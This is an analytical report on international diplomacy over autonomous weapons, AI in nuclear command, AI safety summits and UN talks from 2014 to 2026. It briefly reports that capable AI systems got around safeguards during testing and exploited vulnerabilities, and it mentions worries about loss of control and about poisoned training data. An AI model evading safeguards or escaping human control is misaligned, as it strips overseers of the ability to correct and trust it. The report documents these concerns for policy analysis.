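
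Experts met informally to discuss lethal autonomous weapons each year from 2014 to 2016, and governments then set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 general principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. A review conference in 2021 failed to open treaty negotiations. In 2023 governments asked the group to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that this was the group's first three-year mandate and that governments wanted it to finish early, by the end of 2025.

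The CCW has 128 members and takes decisions by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal that the other 127 support. The military powers take part because this rule lets each of them block proposals. Campaigners against landmines and cluster bombs grew tired of the rule and helped to create treaties in 1997 and 2008 that willing states negotiated outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

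### Disputed definitions

A ban on autonomous weapons can have little effect if it defines them narrowly. In 2018 China told the expert group that it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, that killed indiscriminately, and that could learn on their own to exceed human expectations, a combination that hardly any general would want. China later distinguished between "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined in much the same way, and acceptable ones.

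The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the expert group GGE on LAWS dated 18 December, defines autonomous weapons more broadly. It covers any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening to carry out those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. A drone ordered to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley over the next two hours would therefore fall within the definition, although an officer chose the valley, the time and the type of target.

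Delegations also disagreed about how much human involvement to require. The Red Cross and the campaigners ask for "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's directive refers to appropriate levels of human judgment, which leaves commanders more room. The draft combined the two ideas in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, governments should achieve this by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, making sure that someone can switch the weapon off in time, and preventing it from significantly changing its own mission.

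These measures were the new part of the draft, and nearly all were recommendations. The outright prohibitions mostly repeated existing law, and an army could have accepted all of them without changing its plans. One forbade the use of autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully.

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that the existing laws of war are enough, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. Those laws already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. Russia adds that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Most other governments answer that the people who wrote the laws of war assumed a human would weigh each attack. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon may not know what it will strike, and a court may then find that nobody intended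 the result.

### Deletions on the final day

The expert group finished its work on 4 September 2026. Early that year, some participants complained that the draft no longer included language on predictability and reliability and asked for it to be restored, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The language was back in the text by the last day but was soon removed again.

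American and Russian diplomats had that language removed, along with a reference to ethics and a requirement that a person review AI-selected targets before a strike. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays a Washington Post account based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The two governments made their changes in a closed session, with UN cameras off and outside observers absent. Each had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits.

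The Pentagon's 2023 directive contained provisions similar to those American diplomats removed. In June 2026 President Donald Trump had ordered a new version within 90 days, but the government had not published it by late September. The diplomats may have wanted to allow looser rules at home, or only to keep American policy from becoming an international standard.

The group still adopted its report by consensus. Its Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, called the result monumental when he presented it the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate said it fell well below expectations and blamed a few delegations for the late changes. China welcomed the report and hoped for a next step acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether that should be a treaty.

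### The night of 20 November

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and Pope Leo XIV had called for quick action.

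Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The most detailed account of what followed is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence of drafts he gives is specific:

| Time | What the conference would ask the experts to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
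| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that nobody could explain |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. As Putnam's model predicts, this constraint strengthened his bargaining position, and the other delegations had many reasons to want some result.

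The expert group will now work through 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether its text should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". Activists told the Associated Press that governments had put the matter off for two more years (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Both descriptions fit, because this is the first mandate to ask for an instrument rather than elements of one, but Russia and the United States can each veto any part of its text.

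Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate it elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did. They would probably get stronger rules, and the countries furthest ahead with autonomous weapons would probably not join. The treaty might still shame non-members into some restraint, but its members would give up weapons that their most likely enemies kept.

### The count in New York

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single country can block a resolution, but its resolutions on these subjects are not binding. The figures for 2025 come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

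| Adopted | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against | Abstained |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Against | For |
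| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Against | Abstained |

The 2024 resolution set up informal talks in New York for 2025, as Klare (2024) reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The talks gave countries outside the CCW a chance to speak. In October 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

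The American vote changed the most over these years. Under Biden, the United States opposed a treaty but supported the resolutions. Under Trump, it voted against all three in 2025, including one on military AI much like a text it had supported the year before. The American delegation said this resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

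### Voluntary rules and the shrinking list of signatures

In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), with South Korea as co-host. The organisers did not invite Russia. The United States published its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the conference, listing good practices such as legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch a system off. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

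The REAIM conferences cast a wider net and at first caught both Washington and Beijing:

| Conference | Endorsements of the final text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | No | No |

The non-binding text at A Coruña, Spain, set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Its endorsers included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. Most of the governments that sent delegations did not endorse it, which suggests that even voluntary promises had become less attractive as the weapons became more useful.

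### Why autonomous weapons stayed with officials

American, Russian and Chinese leaders left autonomous weapons to ambassadors, even though most of the conditions that might have brought the subject to a summit were present. Scientists had warned about these weapons since at least 2015, when thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter, and third countries pressed the military powers year after year.

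Governments probably lacked a shared fear strong enough to outweigh the military benefit of autonomous weapons. Fallout from nuclear tests harmed the countries that conducted them as well as everyone else, and in 1972 neither superpower had a missile defence worth keeping. Autonomy, by contrast, already helps armies. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, but a drone that can finish its attack alone remains dangerous after losing its link. A government that gave up this capability while its enemy kept it would lose battles. American negotiators faced much the same choice over missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, and they too were unwilling to give up an advantage.

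A few days before Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of both autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. They made neither pledge at that meeting, but agreed to the nuclear one a year later.

### From three capitals to Woodside

Britain, the United States and France had already promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use their own nuclear weapons. In June 2022 the British defence ministry wrote that its nuclear weapons would remain under human political control however it used AI. That summer the three governments told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep people in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Pentagon repeated the commitment in its Nuclear Posture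 Review in October.

The United States next had to persuade China and Russia to make the same promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The first version of the American political declaration on military AI, released in February 2023, included that promise, but the version that other countries endorsed in November left it out. When Biden and Xi met at Woodside that month, they agreed only that their governments would talk about the risks of advanced AI.

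The United States and China held one session of talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both specialists in technology policy, led the American side. China sent Yang Tao, the diplomat in charge of relations with North America and Oceania. The choice fits each side's public statements after the meeting. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese, who saw chips as part of any discussion of AI, complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two governments announced no result and never held a second session.

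Two weeks before the meeting, Paul Dean, a State Department official, had publicly invited China and Russia to match the promise on nuclear weapons. Neither did at the time. In July China suspended its arms-control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, at a Pacific summit in Lima, Peru. They agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included the point in their readouts. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) later quoted this wording. The two presidents also made a vaguer promise to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

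Biden had two months left in office and wanted a visible result from his talks with Xi. China, which had walked away from formal arms-control talks four months earlier, could give him one while giving up almost nothing and without discussing the size of its arsenal.

The pledge was easy to make because no leader wants a machine to have the final say. Sole authority over nuclear weapons is among a president's or general secretary's greatest powers, and a computer that could launch them on its own would threaten that leader almost as much as the enemy. Each side also had reason to fear a faulty machine on the other. The superpowers made a similar pledge in 1963, when they agreed to keep nuclear bombs out of orbit after already deciding not to put them there.

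### The unofficial channels

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for five years by then. The Brookings Institution and a centre at Tsinghua University began a regular dialogue in 2019, led at first by John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. In 2023 Henry Kissinger met Xi in Beijing. That October he and the political scientist Graham Allison published an article in Foreign Affairs urging the two presidents to begin talks on limits to AI. American AI companies also met Chinese academics privately in Geneva that year, but they discussed the safety of the models rather than nuclear weapons.

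It is hard to tell how much of this influenced the Lima sentence. Unofficial talks let Chinese specialists test an idea at home before their government had to take responsibility for it, much as the Pugwash meetings did for Soviet scientists in the 1960s. But the wording did not have to come from a private dialogue, since the American, British and French governments had published a stronger version two years earlier and Dean had publicly asked for the same thing. The experts probably helped more by showing Beijing that the request was not a trap, though participants in such dialogues have an interest in thinking that they mattered.

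### What the sentence leaves out

The 2022 promise of human control covered actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. The statement Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024 covers only the decision itself. It therefore still allows AI to watch for incoming missiles, estimate what the enemy intends, and recommend a response, and a president with perhaps ten minutes to choose would base the decision on that information.

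On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. He was right; the satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames. Human control was useful in this case because Petrov had grounds to doubt the system, which was new and which he did not fully trust.

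A more accurate warning system could lead officers to trust its alarms more than the odds justify. A system that assesses 10,000 harmless events a year and mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack will raise about one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, and the system would never miss it, about 1,000 of every 1,001 alarms will be false. If the system raised a tenth as many false alarms, officers would see one only about every ten years and would have learned to trust the system, but about 100 of every 101 alarms would still be false.

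Mennesson and Harjani raise further problems in a January 2026 commentary for RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. Engineers have very little real data with which to train or test such a system, because nuclear attacks are so rare. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores a particular threat, possibly without anyone noticing before a crisis.

The pledge does not cover conventional forces either. China's DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so an American AI system choosing targets for a conventional air campaign could destroy nuclear weapons without anyone intending it. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider US-Chinese pledge on human involvement.

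Neither side can check any of this. An inspector would need access to a nuclear power's most secret computers, and knowledge of their weak points would help an attacker. Even with full access, the inspector might see that an officer has a button to press, but could not tell whether that officer would ever refuse the machine's advice.

### Russia and the 2025 resolution

Russia is the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT that has not promised to keep nuclear launch decisions under human control. It also inherited the system that comes closest to automatic nuclear launch. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", in the 1980s to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the leadership. According to former Soviet officers, the designers considered a fully automatic version, but the version that entered service left the final step to a small crew in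 a bunker. Perimeter might therefore pass the Lima test, which shows how little "human control" requires. The crew would have to decide whether to launch with no leaders, no orders and only the system's signal that a war had begun.

The General Assembly's resolution of 1 December 2025 went further than the Lima statement by demanding human control and oversight of the whole network of nuclear command, control and communications, not just the decision to fire. It asked the nuclear powers to publish policies committing to this. It also took note of the Lima statement and the British and French one, and urged others to follow their example.

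No country with nuclear weapons voted for the resolution. The United States voted against it, although the text cited with approval a promise made by the previous US president. The United States, Britain and France objected that the resolution ignored the benefits AI might bring to nuclear command, and China, which abstained, gave a similar reason. According to RSIS, Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The Western objection has some substance, because better warning might prevent a mistaken launch. It also confirms that the nuclear powers mean to use AI in the parts of the system that the Lima statement leaves open.

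### Precedent or restatement

Those who regard Lima as a real precedent can point out that China had never before said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and had declined to say so six months earlier. Nuclear weapons are also the subject Beijing least likes to discuss with Washington. The two presidents agreed on wording about military AI when their officials could not manage a second meeting, and just over a year later most of the world's governments voted for a resolution that cited it. Later leaders can build on that wording more easily than they could start from nothing.

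The sceptics reply that neither country had to change any weapon, procedure or plan. The United States had already been saying the same thing, in stronger terms, for two years. No working group followed to define "human control".

In Lima, the American and Chinese leaders were able to include AI in an agreed statement about nuclear weapons because it covered only the one limit that both already wanted. The sceptics are right that there is no sign the statement restrained anyone. But the 1963 resolution on bombs in orbit also did little to restrain anyone at first, and four years later it became part of a treaty.

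## AI safety summits and United Nations talks, 2023 to 2026

Biden and Xi agreed on the Lima sentence on nuclear launches without involving other governments. Other governments held their own meetings and invited the two leading AI powers. Britain did so first, in November 2023, followed by South Korea, France and India. Meanwhile, the United Nations set up talks open to every country.

These meetings mostly left military AI to the REAIM conferences and the Geneva weapons talks. They focused at first on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on the fear that such models might cause a catastrophe.

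### Bletchley Park, November 2023

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. His government wanted to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris, and China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology.

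All the countries attending the summit, including the United States and China, agreed to a joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control", meaning that a model might not do what its makers want. This was blunt language for Washington and Beijing to share, but the commitments were much weaker. Governments would build a common scientific understanding of the risks and write their own policies, accepting that "our approaches may differ", but none agreed to limit models or allow inspections of them.

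Sunak's government also launched the first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models, and the summit commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament. Four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Six months later, three had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

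Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi met at Woodside and said their governments would talk about AI risk. China and the United States had just endorsed the same warning about catastrophic harm, which probably made that step easier. But officials had been preparing for Woodside for months and might well have produced the same statement anyway.

### Seoul and the company commitments

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly by video. They widened the agenda from safety to "safety, innovation and inclusivity", according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). Ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. Ministers from a larger group of countries promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks. China, which had signed the Bletchley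 Declaration, did not sign the ministers' statement.

The companies promised more than the governments did. Sixteen of them, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Four more joined later, bringing the total to twenty, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

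Each company committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In the framework, the company would explain how it assesses the risks of its frontier models and at what threshold a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced. The company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that threshold.

The companies chose their own thresholds, so two of them could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both keep their commitments. Suppose a model can help a trained biologist make a weapon, but not a novice. A company that set its threshold at meaningful help to a biologist must hold the model back, while one that set it at meaningful help to a novice may release it. Bengio welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor (2024) that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

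### Did the companies keep their word?

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. By the spring of 2025, about a dozen of the twenty companies had published one, though xAI's was only a draft. Zhipu and the French company Mistral were among those that had not.

The Seoul summit did not prompt all of these frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google released its own a few days before the summit. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the French summit or as it opened, so the deadline seems to have had some effect.

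The promises about conduct are harder to judge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish safety information about it until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The commitments set no deadline for reporting on a new model, so neither side could prove its case.

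The most important promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous, is also the hardest for outsiders to check. The company sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and may rewrite its framework later. A company that breaks the commitments faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. By contrast, when Xi promised in 2015 not to steal trade secrets, he faced a signed American sanctions order.

Government testing improved after a slow start. By the end of 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies still decided how much access to give the institutes and could release a model regardless of the findings.

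### Paris: investment instead of thresholds

France and India co-chaired the third meeting, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to show that Europe could compete, and announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France as the summit began. The United States sent Vice President JD Vance and China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, both more senior in practice than most ministers at the earlier meetings.

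Vance told the delegates that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations", according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. He also warned foreign governments against tightening rules on American technology companies.

The final statement called for open, inclusive and ethical AI, opposed market concentration and set up an observatory for AI's energy use. Fifty-eight countries signed it, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). China signed, but the United States did not, and neither did Britain, which had started the summits. Britain said the text did not go far enough on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable*. Vance, by contrast, objected to regulation in general.

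After the Seoul summit, governments were supposed to discuss risk thresholds in France. In the Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, they only "note the voluntary commitments" made at the earlier summits.

### New Delhi: a trade fair and a declaration

India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, was the first of the series held in a developing country. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government wanted to discuss what AI could do for the world's poor and to promote Indian industry. Hundreds of thousands of people came over six days. The event was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that investors pledged about $200 billion.

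China was almost entirely absent from the New Delhi summit, partly because it fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Michael Kratsios of the White House told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day, the United States and China were among 86 countries that endorsed the summit's declaration. Both could endorse it because it contained only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The number of endorsers later passed 90, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.

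Companies also made new commitments in New Delhi, this time to share data on how people use AI and to improve its performance in neglected languages. Perrigo found no overt mention of the earlier efforts to coordinate government action on AI risks.

| Summit | What governments endorsed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A warning of possible catastrophic harm; shared research | Yes | Yes |
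| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | Work on common thresholds for severe risks | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary principles on access, trust and cooperation | Yes | Yes |

The change of subject was partly a retreat, but it also suited countries with few chips and no frontier model of their own. They have more to gain this year from access to AI than from thresholds for models that foreign companies build, and they gained influence over the agenda as the meetings grew from 28 countries to about 90. But no American or Chinese leader travelled to any of the four summits, and by 2026 they no longer had much reason to.

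### Talks at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States proposed the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China proposed the second, in July, on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

In September 2024, governments agreed on the Global Digital Compact, promising a scientific panel and a regular forum on AI. The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025, and Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the decision in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*. Arab News' *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reports that the Assembly confirmed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 and that the United States voted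 against.

According to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, the panel warned in June 2026 that AI might cause a catastrophe, either on its own or through malicious use, and that the technology was outpacing governments' ability to adapt.

The forum, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with El Salvador and Estonia co-chairing for the United Nations (2026). More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. They did not negotiate an agreement. The two chairs instead wrote a summary in which they identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

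- AI holds great promise, but countries need the capacity to build and govern it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would object to any of these points, which do not include the panel's warning of catastrophe, issued only weeks earlier. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still value the forum as a rare opportunity while other avenues for international cooperation are closing. The second session is due in New York in May 2027.

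### China's own organisation

China has used the UN talks while also promoting a separate organisation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and Xi repeated the proposal to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Beijing presents the body as a way to give developing countries a larger voice and a share in the technology. It would also place an international AI organisation in China and help Chinese companies find users abroad.

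At the opening of Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies", according to UN News (2026). China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, most of them developing, according to Asia Times (2026).

These partnerships were probably not the main reason Washington sought talks with Beijing, although Chinese commentators claimed that they had alarmed it into doing so. News of the planned talks came four days after the partnerships, and Trump said that he and Xi had already discussed AI in Beijing in May. Competition for the developing world may have added to an American interest that already existed.

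The partnerships also do little to limit AI. A government that receives Chinese models and training gets no say in how China tests its most capable systems.

### Control returns to the agenda

In the autumn of 2026, smaller groups of governments returned to the subject of the Bletchley summit. On 21 September, three days before Xi was due in Washington, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission jointly called for mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Governments at Bletchley had worried mainly about what models might do later, but the leaders said they were acting because capable AI systems had recently got around safeguards during testing and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

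On 9 November Macron hosted about 50 people, most of them by video, at a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

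The Paris Call is more specific than any of the four summit declarations. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including those still in training or used only by their own staff. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels, and all signatories will share information about serious incidents. The promise of outside testing is weaker, because developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked teeth.

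Published versions of the 2026 Paris declaration differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies and notes that others may still join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. The Dutch text and the French one, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian text does not, a difference that negotiators of an arms-control treaty would have argued over at length.

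Two weeks later, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also describes the summit's outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action, whose main request is for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had also urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

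Guterres suggested that governments start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He made the proposal about five weeks before the end of his term, so his successor will have to carry it out.

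### Do texts without Washington and Beijing matter?

Critics of these meetings argue that a declaration signed by countries such as Norway and Bahrain doesn't restrain anyone who could cause the harm, because companies build frontier models elsewhere. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo in New Delhi that almost all of this work happens in the United States and some of it in China, so the two countries don't need "much of the rest of the world to weigh in".

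The record mostly supports them. The United States and China both signed the least demanding texts but stayed out of the more demanding Paris Call. Google and Meta could decline to join it without obvious consequences.

The critics' argument is weaker for companies, which can make promises that their governments will not. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Call, although the United States did not. An American company that wants customers and government contracts in Europe has some reason to keep governments there content, though those governments use little of that leverage when they rely on voluntary promises.

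The institutes and shared scientific reports support the case for the summits better than the declarations do. Bengio's report, written with experts from many countries, including the United States and China, gives governments a common account of the evidence. Shared science has limits, as the test-ban negotiators learned when the Geneva experts' 1958 agreement broke down within months. The institutes may be worth more because they employ people who can examine a model and brief a minister, and few governments had such people in 2023.

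Third countries have sometimes influenced the great powers. Pressure from countries exposed to fallout helped keep a nuclear test ban under discussion, but the superpowers signed one only when it suited them both. Countries without frontier models could apply similar pressure over AI, but they have no equivalent of fallout so far, since no AI accident has visibly harmed the public in many countries at once.

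### The Manchester Compact

Britain is making the most ambitious attempt to bring the two powers in. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, presenting the country as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called his proposed agreement the Manchester Compact.

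The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls for four things. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. More broadly, the public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

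Burnham's warning was based largely on advice from the institute that Sunak had founded for Bletchley, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The first summit therefore helped bring AI to a national leader's attention three years later, although he does not govern a leading AI power.

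The G20 suits the purpose better than a meeting of willing countries because the United States and China both belong to it. But its leaders work by consensus, so either country can remove anything it dislikes. Britain needs the support of both, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out, and Trump had already rejected global AI rules at Shenzhen. The G20 endorsed a rule against commercial hacking in November 2015, two months after Obama and Xi agreed on it. Burnham has no such US-Chinese agreement to build on for most of what he wants. He may find it easiest to begin with incident reporting, since Washington and Beijing set up their own channel for AI incidents in September. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

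## The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and planned a fourth meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They agreed that their governments would hold regular talks on AI and set up a line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they also agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

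### Beijing, 14 and 15 May

On 17 May, the White House published its list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). According to the list, China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of American farm goods, address American worries about rare-earth supplies, and join the United States in a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment. These results covered all three concrete aims that Chatham House had identified before the summit. AI does not appear in the list.

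Two days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about AI at his daily briefing. He said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges about it and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

American officials had also discussed AI, but only in spoken remarks. Bessent said the two countries would start talks, probably within four to eight weeks, on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Trump mentioned "guardrails". Both remarks appear in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a post in the newsletter logogram by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Some reporters said AI was absent from the summit, a fair reading of the only list of results Washington had published.

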